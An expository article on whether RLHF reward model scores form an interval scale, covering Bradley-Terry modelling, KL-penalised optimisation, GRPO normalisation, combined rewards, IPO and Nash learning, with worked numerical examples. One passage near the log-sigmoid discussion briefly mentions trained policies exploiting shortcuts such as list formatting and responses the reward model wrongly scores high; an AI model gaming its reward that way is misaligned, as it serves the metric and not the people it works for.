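# Whether reward model scores form an interval scale, and how to test the scale of preference data

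## Measurement scales and how reward models get their scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response to it and returns one number, the reward score, which represents how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have used reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a language model on people's judgements when nobody can write down a rule for what makes a good answer. People choose between pairs of responses rather than scoring them, and a statistical model turns those choices into scores. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score high on average.

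Measurement theory, a field shared by psychology and philosophy, studies when we can learn about things by doing arithmetic on the numbers assigned to them. For example, we can learn something from an average weight but not from an average house number. The field's basic vocabulary comes from a dispute about measuring loudness.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone can measure human sensation. The committee debated for seven years without reaching agreement. Its test case was a loudness scale developed by the Harvard psychologist Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) traced the deadlock to the word "measurement" and proposed sorting scales by how all their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

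Temperature can illustrate the three kinds of scale that matter for reward scores. Suppose someone dips a hand into several baths and labels them 1 for cold, 2 for tepid, 3 for warm and 4 for hot. These labels form an ordinal scale, which means they show only the order of the baths. Any increasing transformation of them would be just as good, so the labels could also be 1, 5, 6 and 90. Many psychological scales are ordinal. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of people rating their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, where there is no obvious reason to think that going from 5 to 6 is the same increase in strength of opinion as going from 6 to 7.

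A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful as well as order. The only changes allowed are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding a constant, x′ = ax + b. Converting to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and the ratio is the same in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. Ratios between the readings themselves do change, because the zero point on either thermometer is a convention. 60 is twice 30 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86.

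The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero. The only transformation a ratio scale allows is multiplication by a positive constant, such as converting kilograms to pounds, and it makes sense to call one value double another.

Stevens tied each kind of scale to the statistics it can support. An ordinal scale supports the median but not the mean. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, is ordinal. If one box holds minerals of hardness 1, 2 and 9, and another holds minerals of hardness 3, 3 and 5, the first box has the higher mean, 4 against 3.67. Replacing every number with its square root keeps the minerals in the same order, but the means become 1.80 and 1.90, so the second box now has the higher mean. The second box has the higher median both before and after. This reversal of means cannot happen on an interval scale, because changing every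 x to ax + b, with a > 0, changes every mean m to am + b, and the higher mean stays higher.

Stevens saw little point in prohibiting averages of ordinal scores, which psychologists computed all the time, often with useful results. But he warned that these averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, and the scale itself doesn't show whether the steps are equal.

### When a statement about numbers is meaningful

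Stevens's test for statistics also applies to whole statements. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, held that a statement using numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if it stays true or stays false under every transformation the scale allows. Whether the mass of the sun is greater than a million depends on the unit, but the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth in any unit. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the measurement theorist Fred Roberts's example of the claim that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo, which is meaningful because it is false on every scale of weight.

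Suppes also gave an example closer to reward scores. Suppose a test only ranks people by intellectual ability, and a seven-year-old scores 3 while a twelve-year-old scores 7. Dividing each score by age gives the younger child 0.43 and the older child 0.58. But the test could equally have given the younger child a 6, which preserves the ranking, and that child's ratio would then be 0.86, higher than the older child's. A psychological theory based on points per year of age would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

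The claim that response A is better than response B requires only that reward scores form an ordinal scale. The claim that A improves on B by twice as much as C improves on D requires an interval scale. The claim that A is twice as good as B would require a ratio scale, but ordinary reward training doesn't depend on such claims.

Some statisticians have never accepted that scale types should decide which calculations are legitimate. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) records their objection that a statistical procedure makes assumptions about how numbers are distributed and can be run on numbers of any origin. Hand traces much of the dispute to two different ideas of measurement. On the representational view, numbers represent relations that already hold among objects, as lengths represent which rods extend past which others. On the operational view, a measurement is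 any precisely specified procedure that yields a number, and the number is judged by what it predicts. A reward model easily counts as a measuring instrument in the operational sense, but that is a weak defence of averaging its scores, because RLHF goes beyond prediction and treats the score as an amount of something to be increased.

### From choices to scores to a trained policy

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as having two training stages. Developers first train a reward model on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers so that it can rate any piece of text, then optimise the language model against those ratings.

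To produce preference data, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces collect graded ratings. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that allows no tie but lets the rater mark how strongly one response wins. He says that in practice almost everyone reduces these grades to a pair, with one response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". This discards the rater's judgment of how much better the winner was before training begins. The remaining choice depends on the responses' helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the layout of the screen.

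Next, developers build the scoring network. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the usual design. It starts from an existing language model, which already turns text into a rich internal representation, and adds a small output layer that converts the representation at the end of the response into a single number. At first the number is arbitrary. Training gives it content by requiring that differences between scores predict the raters' choices, and the link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a rater chooses A over B at

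P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the logistic function, squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Put the other way round, the difference in scores equals the log-odds of the choice, the natural logarithm of P(A over B) divided by P(B over A). For each pair in the data, training then tries to make the following loss small:

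loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose response A scores 3 and response B scores 2. The difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. In the second case, the training algorithm adjusts the network to narrow the gap or reverse it. If many raters judged these two responses and 73 in 100 chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a difference of almost exactly 1. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same loss, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences.

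*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that preference datasets typically compare a given pair of responses to a prompt only once. A score difference of 1 is therefore usually the network's estimate, generalised from similar pairs, rather than a summary of 73 picks in 100 comparisons of the same pair.

In the second stage, developers train the language model itself, which researchers call the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. The optimiser tries to maximise the average score across prompts and responses, minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on a limited range of text, and its scores become less reliable on responses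 unlike that text.

### Three questions about the scores

Someone who treats reward scores as a quantity is making several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

Uniqueness is the extent to which the formula and the data determine the scores. Comparisons of averages are safe if only the zero and unit can change, but not if a nonlinear transformation of the scores would serve equally well. Averages of mineral hardness have the same problem. How much uniqueness one needs depends on the use. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model need only rank responses as the true reward would, which is an ordinal requirement. A training target that averages scores appears to require more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model with random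 noise, but only by assuming that the noise has a scale of exactly 1, so the size of one point on the score scale depends on that assumption.

The structure question is whether raters' choices have the pattern that the formula requires. This has to be tested empirically, since a network will produce scores either way. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) treated this as the first problem of any theory of measurement. Before using numbers, they argued, one must show that the relations among the objects have the same form as the relations among the numbers. They added that some set of numbers can always be found to match a finite body of observations, so a match is an achievement only if it uses simple, familiar relations such as "greater than" and "plus". Their second problem was uniqueness, and they thought both problems had definite answers that do not depend on what the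 experimenter wants.

The value question is whether the resulting scale measures what training should increase. This question falls outside Suppes and Zinnes's scheme, and mathematics alone cannot settle it. Lambert and colleagues list among the assumptions behind RLHF that all preferences can be quantified and that a higher reward score corresponds to better behaviour. Even if both hold, a gain of two points may not be worth twice a gain of one, because the second assumption concerns only the order of scores.

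A yes on uniqueness does not imply a yes on structure or value. The formula's algebra fixes the score differences, and a network can have a unique best fit even to choices that violate the formula. Choices that obey the formula perfectly would still yield a scale of how readily people pick one response over another, which may differ from how much better the response is.

An example that Hand takes from the philosopher Brian Ellis illustrates the gap between structure and value. If we combine rods by laying them end to end, the numbers that add up correctly are ordinary lengths. If we instead lay two rods at right angles and count the rod that closes the triangle as their sum, the numbers that add up correctly are squared lengths. Rods of 3 and 4 then combine to match a rod of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Both procedures give a ratio scale, but the two scales can rank averages differently. A pair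 of rods 1 and 8 metres long has a lower average length than a pair of 5-metre rods (4.5 against 5) but a higher average squared length (32.5 against 25). A carpenter who needs skirting board should go by length because of what the job requires, which testing the rods would not reveal.

Hand warned that forgetting this is dangerous in practice. A proxy for what we care about can be well defined, precise and statistically sound, and still distort the original aim once someone uses it for control. His examples were school league tables and the exercise that graded research in British university departments.

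## Which uses of reward scores need more than a ranking

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which a reward model scores 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives B averages 1, and a policy that gives A or C with equal chance averages 1.5, so the second policy is better by average reward. Replacing every score with its square root keeps the responses in the same order but changes their scores to 0, 1 and 1.73. The first policy still averages 1, but the second now averages 0.87. If the scores form only an ordinal scale, then, as with mineral hardness, we cannot use averages to decide which policy is better.

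Some uses of reward scores need only a ranking. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the sample contains A, B and C, the developer keeps C both before and after the square root, and any other increasing transformation would also leave C on top. Maximising the average score would also need only a ranking if the policy could give any response to any prompt without penalty, because it would then give the top response every time. The spacing of the scores matters when something prevents this, such as the penalty in RLHF for moving away from the starting model.

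### How the penalty uses the gaps between scores

Call the starting model the reference policy. Training usually looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution, which gives each response y a probability proportional to

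(reference probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and β is 1. The exponentials of the scores 0, 1 and 3 are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If the scores are replaced by their square roots, the probabilities are about 0.11, 0.29 and 0.60. The policy based on the square roots gives the worst response more than twice as often, although both reward models rank the responses identically.

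Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, because it multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, which then cancels. Doubling every score would raise the probability of C to 0.98, unless the developer also doubled β. The unit of the scores and β therefore act as a single setting, and developers who try several values of β are also choosing a unit.

The gap between C and B is 2 points, so training makes C e², or about 7.4, times as likely as B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 7.4 to 1 is also the odds that a rater chooses C over B. Penalised training thus treats the log-odds of a choice as an amount of value. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where this looks wrong. Raters prefer one response to a reference answer 99% of the time and another response to it 99.9% of the time. With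 β at 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten, even though people would see little difference between them if the reference answer was already good. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a learned reward model could reliably tell two such responses apart.

### When averages of scores are legitimate

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which we can rank gambles by the average of a number assigned to each outcome. A policy's behaviour on one prompt is a gamble over responses, so the same conditions apply directly to a developer's preferences between policies.

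Completeness requires that, for any two policies, the developer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. Continuity requires that if P is better than Q, and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. Independence requires that if the developer prefers P to Q, they still prefer the first to the second after each is mixed with the same share of a third policy.

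If the developer's preferences meet all four conditions, there are scores whose averages rank the policies correctly. These scores, known as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, form an interval scale, and their spacing represents preferences between gambles. If A, B and C score 0, 1 and 3, always getting B is exactly as good as getting C one time in three and A otherwise. Taking the square roots of the scores keeps the same ranking, but C would then have to turn up 58% of the time for the gamble to be as good as B. Raters who compare two finished responses never choose between such gambles, so the spacing of reward scores must come from something other than preferences between gambles.

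Independence is the easiest of the four conditions to doubt. Suppose a developer finds two poems equally good but would rather have a policy that alternates between them than one that always gives the same poem. This preference violates independence, and no scores for the individual poems can represent it, because two equal scores average to the same score. Developers sometimes want variety, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a way to train for it alongside quality.

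### Trading one prompt against another

A real policy answers many prompts, and improving its answers to some of them can make others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum of MIT extend the theory to this case. They start from a developer's preferences over whole models, such as a preference for GPT-4o over Grok 3. They prove that these preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent if and only if there are scores r(x, y), for each response y to each prompt x, such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total of

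π(y | x) × r(x, y), summed over all prompts and responses,

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The proof borrows a theorem about choice under uncertainty. Each prompt takes the place of a possible state of the world, and each response takes the place of an outcome. Decision theorists usually add the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Whitfill and Slocum drop it, since a response that suits one prompt may be useless for another.

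They also prove how much freedom the scores have. Two sets of scores rank all models the same way exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a must be the same for all of them. Suppose the example has a second prompt, with responses D and E scoring 0 and 1.5. One model gives C and D, for a total of 3, and another gives B and E, for a total of 2.5. Adding 100 to both scores on the second prompt raises both totals by 100 and leaves the first model ahead. Doubling those scores instead raises the second model's total to 4 and puts it ahead, though the change of unit would seem harmless to someone looking only at the second prompt. Comparing models therefore requires an interval scale on each prompt and a common unit across prompts, so that one point stands for the same amount of value on every prompt.

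The total counts each prompt once, so the scores must reflect both how often users send a prompt and how much depends on the answer. If a developer instead samples training prompts in proportion to their use, the sampling already accounts for frequency, and a point should be worth the same on every sampled prompt. Because the constants are separate, a policy's average scores on different kinds of prompts don't show where it performs better. A policy that averages 5 on medical prompts and 2 on coding prompts isn't necessarily better at medicine, since adding 4 to every coding score would reverse the comparison without changing the ranking of any two models.

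Whitfill and Slocum looked for conflicts between prompts in a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start. This suggests that improving the policy on some prompts made it worse on others, although noise or poor generalisation can also raise the loss on a held-out prompt.

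The paper's main theorem is that no algorithm that sees only ordinal comparisons of responses can always find the most preferred model among those available. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 and the other prefers model 2. Since their ordinal comparisons are identical, any algorithm must give both of them the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. In the paper's example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, while the other gives better responses on two of the three prompts, but those improvements are worth very little.

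The two developers in the proof agree about individual responses and about every gamble between responses to the same prompt. Even a perfect von Neumann-Morgenstern scale for each prompt would therefore not help the algorithm, because it would still not know how to weigh score differences on one prompt against those on another. Ordinal comparisons of whole models could supply this information, since the paper's first theorem derives its scores from such comparisons.

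Bradley-Terry scores may still be useful for these trade-offs, because the theorem assumes that each comparison records only which response is better. Actual raters vary in their choices, and the share who pick a response is more than ordinal information. If 95% of raters prefer the corrected medical advice and 60% prefer the better spelling, the data contain a difference that the proof leaves out. Whitfill and Slocum argue separately against relying on such frequencies, based partly on raters' stated willingness to pay for improvements. The theorem also covers every possible set of preferences, and an algorithm that fails for some of them may still work well for the preferences developers tend to have.

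With stronger assumptions, order can reveal much more. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the average utility of raters who disagree. They first show that standard reward training can get even the order wrong. Suppose 70% of raters give one response a utility of 1, the other 30% give it −10, and all of them give a second response 0. The first response's average utility is −2.3, below the second's. If each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the 70% group picks the first response 73% of the time and the 30% group almost never does. The first response still wins 51% of all comparisons, so training gives it the higher score.

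Aouad and colleagues prove that the majority choice reveals which response has the higher average utility if raters' departures from the average are symmetric. The 70/30 example violates this condition, and the majority choice is wrong there too. They then consider utilities that are weighted sums of text features. With symmetry and enough variety in the pairs, order alone determines the average weights up to one common multiplier, which β can absorb. This gives a common unit across prompts, but only because the model assumes that each feature carries the same weight wherever it appears. In a simulation that did not impose symmetry, with artificial raters modelled on real users, their method cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

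### Dividing scores by their spread

Many recent training methods are versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers introduced in 2024. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the group mean is harmless under the theorem about allowed changes because it only shifts each prompt's scores by a constant, but dividing by the standard deviation applies a separate multiplier to each prompt.

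For a group of A, B and C, the mean is 1.33, the standard deviation is 1.25, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. If three responses to another prompt score 0, 0.01 and 0.03, their advantages are exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any common unit the scores had, so a prompt where the responses barely differ has as much influence as one where the differences are a hundred times larger.

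*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a language model for research on catalysts, justifies the division on the grounds that raw rewards may have unstable scales and be hard to compare across prompts. If the scores have no common unit across prompts, the division loses no meaningful information, but it doesn't create a common unit either. It gives every prompt's spread equal weight, which is a judgement about how much each prompt matters.

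GRPO also depends on the spacing of rewards within each group, even after the division. Taking the square root changes B's advantage from −0.27 to 0.13, so training would encourage B instead of discouraging it. Groups of two are an exception. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, which depends only on their order.

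The division changes what is maximised even when the reward has a clear unit, as it does for mathematics problems. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the average reward is the success rate p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p. A small gain on a problem that the policy solves 5% or 95% of the time gets a weight of about 4.6, compared with 2 for a problem it solves half the time. Raising a success rate from 85% to 95% therefore counts about 1.7 times as much as raising one from 50% to 60%.

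Practitioners know this as difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a fix called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the mean but skips the division. The noise in reward model scores is another reason to consider skipping it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* treats each score as true utility plus noise. When the true utilities in a group are close together, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise. In its experiments, skipping the division helped with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference on mathematics, where the rewards were reliable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by deriving a lower limit on the error of each prompt's update that rises as the variance of the prompt's rewards shrinks.

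One argument for keeping the division is that it adapts the size of each training step to the prompt (*Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, 2026). One of the paper's algorithms also samples prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards before dividing by it. The two factors cancel on average, so training keeps the adapted steps and still optimizes the raw success rate. Dividing every prompt's rewards by the same standard deviation would also preserve a common unit.

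Ordinary GRPO has no such correction, and its division can change the result of training as well as its speed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a reward for variety and calculated that the division would shift the final mix of answers by up to 0.19 in probability. In the cases the paper checked, 9-billion-parameter models finished within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

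### Adding scores from several reward models

A developer who wants helpful and harmless responses may train a separate reward model for each property and add the scores, usually with weights. The weights set how many points of helpfulness offset the loss of one point of harmlessness. This rate has to be right at every level of both scores and on every prompt, so each model needs an interval scale with the same unit on every prompt. Even best-of-n sampling depends on the spacing of scores when they are added, because an increasing transformation of one model's scores can change which response has the highest sum.

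Wang and colleagues give an example of how adding log-odds across two properties can mislead. Raters prefer one response to a reference answer 90% of the time on each property. They prefer a second response to the reference 45% of the time on one property and 99% of the time on the other. Each response's log-odds add up to about 4.4, so the two get equal scores, even though the second does worse than the reference on one property more often than not.

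Their remedy begins by redefining the goal. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the policy to sample from the good responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The formula for the best penalised policy then shows that training should maximise

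u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Far below the reference, u rises almost one point for each point of r, but above the reference it soon flattens out. If B is the reference in the running example, the optimal probabilities for A, B and C become 0.16, 0.30 and 0.53, and the policy that always gives B now narrowly beats the one that gives A or C. Adding transformed scores for several properties gives the log-probability that a response is good on all of them, if the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. The joint probability for the pair of 90% results is then about 1.8 times that for the 45% and 99% results.

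The log-sigmoid transformation needs more than an interval scale. Doubling the reward scores would change the probabilities, so the score differences must be actual log-odds. The transformation also needs a reference score, because reward training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, and the log-sigmoid is nonlinear and therefore sensitive to that constant. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score for each prompt, the results got worse. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory of allowed changes predicts.

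Policies trained on the transformed helpfulness or harmlessness score won more comparisons than policies trained on raw scores, at every distance from the starting model. They also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists. These gains show that raw scores were not the best numbers to average, but they may come partly from reducing the training incentive to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores very high. Best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses gives cleaner evidence about spacing because it doesn't train the policy. The transformed sum also won there, but the test counted a response as a success only if it beat the median on both properties, which is close to what the transformed sum rewards by design.

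Dividing by the group's spread can undo the developer's choice of weights. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines a small bonus added to the main reward in GRPO. If every response in a group fails the main task, the bonus may be the only part of the reward that differs. Shrinking the bonuses tenfold, from 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 0.1 and 0.3, then leaves the advantages unchanged. In the paper's experiments, varying the bonus's weight over a tenfold range did not prevent training from collapsing.

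### Training on how often a response wins

Some methods avoid relying on the spacing of scores by working directly with choice probabilities. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a family of training targets. Each target applies an increasing function Ψ to the probability that raters prefer the policy's response to one drawn from a fixed comparison policy, averages the result and subtracts the usual penalty.

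If Ψ(p) is the log-odds of p and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the target is equivalent to ordinary reward maximisation. The log-odds that y beats y′ equal r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. But the raters' choices don't require Ψ to be the log-odds. With log-odds, raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ slightly more than raising one from 50% to 90%.

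Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend using p itself (the identity function) and call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). If the comparison policy gives A, B and C equally often, their chances of winning are 0.27, 0.45 and 0.78, and the optimal probabilities with β at 1 are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.43. The policy stays closer to the reference policy than it would under reward maximisation because a win probability cannot exceed 1.

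This limit matters most when preferences look certain. If raters always choose one response over another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite gap between their scores, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β. Small samples can easily make preferences look certain. Even if raters prefer a response 80% of the time, the observed rate after a single comparison is 0% or 100%. DPO is vulnerable to this problem, whereas a separately trained reward model usually avoids such extreme scores. IPO gives each comparison a finite target. It trains the policy until its log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one exceed the reference policy's by about 1/(2β).

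*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed comparison policy with the strongest possible opponent. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It also shows that maximising reward and maximising wins can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. In its example, three responses score 0, log 9 and log 2, and policies must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from giving the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. Always giving the third response averages only 0.69, but it narrowly beats the other policy, winning 50 of 99 comparisons. Without the restriction, both goals would pick the second response.

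Win probabilities have no arbitrary zero or unit, so their average is simply the chance of winning a randomly drawn comparison. These methods also don't need preferences to put responses in a consistent order. If most raters prefer the first response to the third, the third to the second and the second to the first, no scores can represent the majority's choices, but the policy that Munos and colleagues look for still exists, and it mixes the three. Trading an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another is still a problem. A developer who maximises wins counts a win on spelling as much as a win on medical advice, without considering what either improvement is worth.

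Researchers still build on both methods. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO as ordinary RLHF in which the reward is the chance of beating the reference policy. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a version of IPO because it keeps preferences bounded and allows them to be non-transitive. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) extends Nash learning to risk-sensitive players.

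*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) combines comparisons with GRPO. In one setup it tests, a judge compares every pair of responses to the same query, and each response's win rate becomes its reward. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring response, A, B and C get rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. An increasing transformation of the original scores cannot change these rewards, so the method needs only the order of the scores. The rewards are equally spaced whatever the gaps between the original scores, so the two policies from the start of the section now tie at 0.5.

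*GOPO* (2026) also trains on the ranking of reward scores within a group, which needs neither an interval scale nor a common unit. But its evaluation compares the resulting policy with a GRPO policy partly by average reward on the same prompts, which needs both. It also reports how often a language model judge prefers each policy's responses, a measure that does not depend on the scale of the reward scores.

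### The weakest scale for each use

| Use of the scores | Weakest scale that supports it | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses to one prompt | Ordinal | Any increasing transformation, which can differ between prompts |
| Training on ranks or win rates within a group | Ordinal, with equal steps imposed by the method | Any increasing transformation, which can differ between prompts |
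| Comparing two policies' average reward on one prompt | Interval | One positive multiplier and one constant |
| Comparing two policies' average reward over the same set of prompts | Interval, with a common unit across prompts | One positive multiplier for all prompts and a constant for each |
| Maximising average reward minus a penalty | Interval, with a common unit across prompts | A constant for each prompt, and one positive multiplier if β changes with it |
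| GRPO with division by the group's spread | Interval within each prompt, or ordinal for groups of two | A positive multiplier and a constant for each prompt |
| Adding scores from several reward models | Interval for each model, with a common unit across prompts and a fixed exchange rate between models | A constant for each model and prompt, and a multiplier for each model if its weight changes to match |
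| Log-sigmoid transformation | Differences that equal log-odds, plus a reference response for each prompt | A constant for each prompt |
| Comparing one policy's average reward on two different sets of prompts | Interval, with a common unit and a common zero across prompts | One positive multiplier and one constant for all prompts |
| IPO and Nash learning | No scale for responses, since they use choice probabilities directly | None, because probabilities have a fixed zero and unit |

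## What the Bradley-Terry model fixes, and on what conditions

Comparing policies across prompts requires an interval scale with a common unit. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one if raters choose as its formula predicts and we know how often they choose each response. We can test the formula's accuracy, but we can't tell from ordinary preference data how often raters would choose each response, because most pairs appear only once.

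### When the choice probabilities are known

If responses A, B and C have scores 0, 1 and 3, as before, the model predicts that raters choose B over A 73% of the time, C over B 88% of the time and C over A 95% of the time. These percentages are enough to recover the gaps between the scores, because each gap is the log-odds of the choice. Only the zero point is arbitrary. If the scores were doubled to 0, 2 and 6, the model would wrongly predict that raters choose B over A 88% of the time.

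Statisticians set the zero point by convention. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend making the scores sum to zero, which gives the estimated scores the smallest total variance. The logistic function sets the unit, so a one-point gap means the higher-scoring response wins with odds of e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1.

The data fix the score gap between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If raters compare A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C follows by addition, even if nobody compares A with C. If no chain connects two groups of responses, we can add any constant to one group's scores without changing the model's prediction for any pair that raters compared.

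Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can be shifted by their own constant. By Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, these shifts don't affect comparisons between policies. But if raters compare A with B and D with E on a single prompt, and no comparisons link the two pairs, the data don't determine how far apart the two pairs' scores are, which affects average reward.

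### When we know only that the link is increasing

The link function turns a difference in scores into a choice probability. Suppose we know that it is strictly increasing and the same for every pair, but not that it is logistic. Then a higher choice probability means a larger difference in scores, but we can't calculate how much larger.

In the example, the gap between A and C is the widest, followed by the gap between B and C, then the gap between A and B. An interval scale lets us choose two values freely, so we can set A to 0 and C to 3. B must then lie between 0 and 1.5, because it is closer to A than to C.

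Even these loose bounds rule out the square-root scores 0, 1 and 1.73, which put B closer to C than to A. They also show that a policy giving A or C with equal chance, which averages 1.5, beats one that always gives B. They don't show whether B beats a policy that gives C one time in three and A otherwise, because that policy averages 1 and B's score could be above or below 1.

More responses narrow the bounds. Suppose raters choose C over a new response D exactly as often as they choose D over A. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, call D a stochastic midpoint, and it must score 1.5. A midpoint between A and D scores 0.75, and one between that response and D scores 1.125. If raters usually prefer B to the response at 0.75 but usually prefer the response at 1.125 to B, then B lies between them. With enough midpoints, we could locate B at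 1 as precisely as we liked without using the logistic formula. We could then plot the choice probabilities against the score gaps to find the link function.

The economist Gerard Debreu proved a general result of this kind in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates it, two conditions are enough to guarantee scores for which

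P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Here P(a,b) is the probability that a rater chooses a over b, and u is the score. The two conditions are the quadruple condition, explained below, and solvability, which requires enough responses to fill the gaps. For instance, if a beats b at least 80% of the time and beats c at most 80% of the time, some response must exist that a beats exactly 80% of the time. Davidson and Marschak add that scores obtained this way form an interval scale. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), an essay from around 1960 that Cambridge later put online, uses the same geometry for choice probabilities and for actions with several independent factors, which are the subject of additive conjoint measurement.

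A prompt has very many possible responses, so near-midpoints probably exist, but a preference dataset may contain only two of those responses. For a small set, Davidson and Marschak suggest ranking the choice probabilities and checking whether any scores satisfy the resulting inequalities. Ten responses give 45 pairs to rank but only ten unknown scores. If such scores exist, they can usually change somewhat without violating the inequalities, as B's could.

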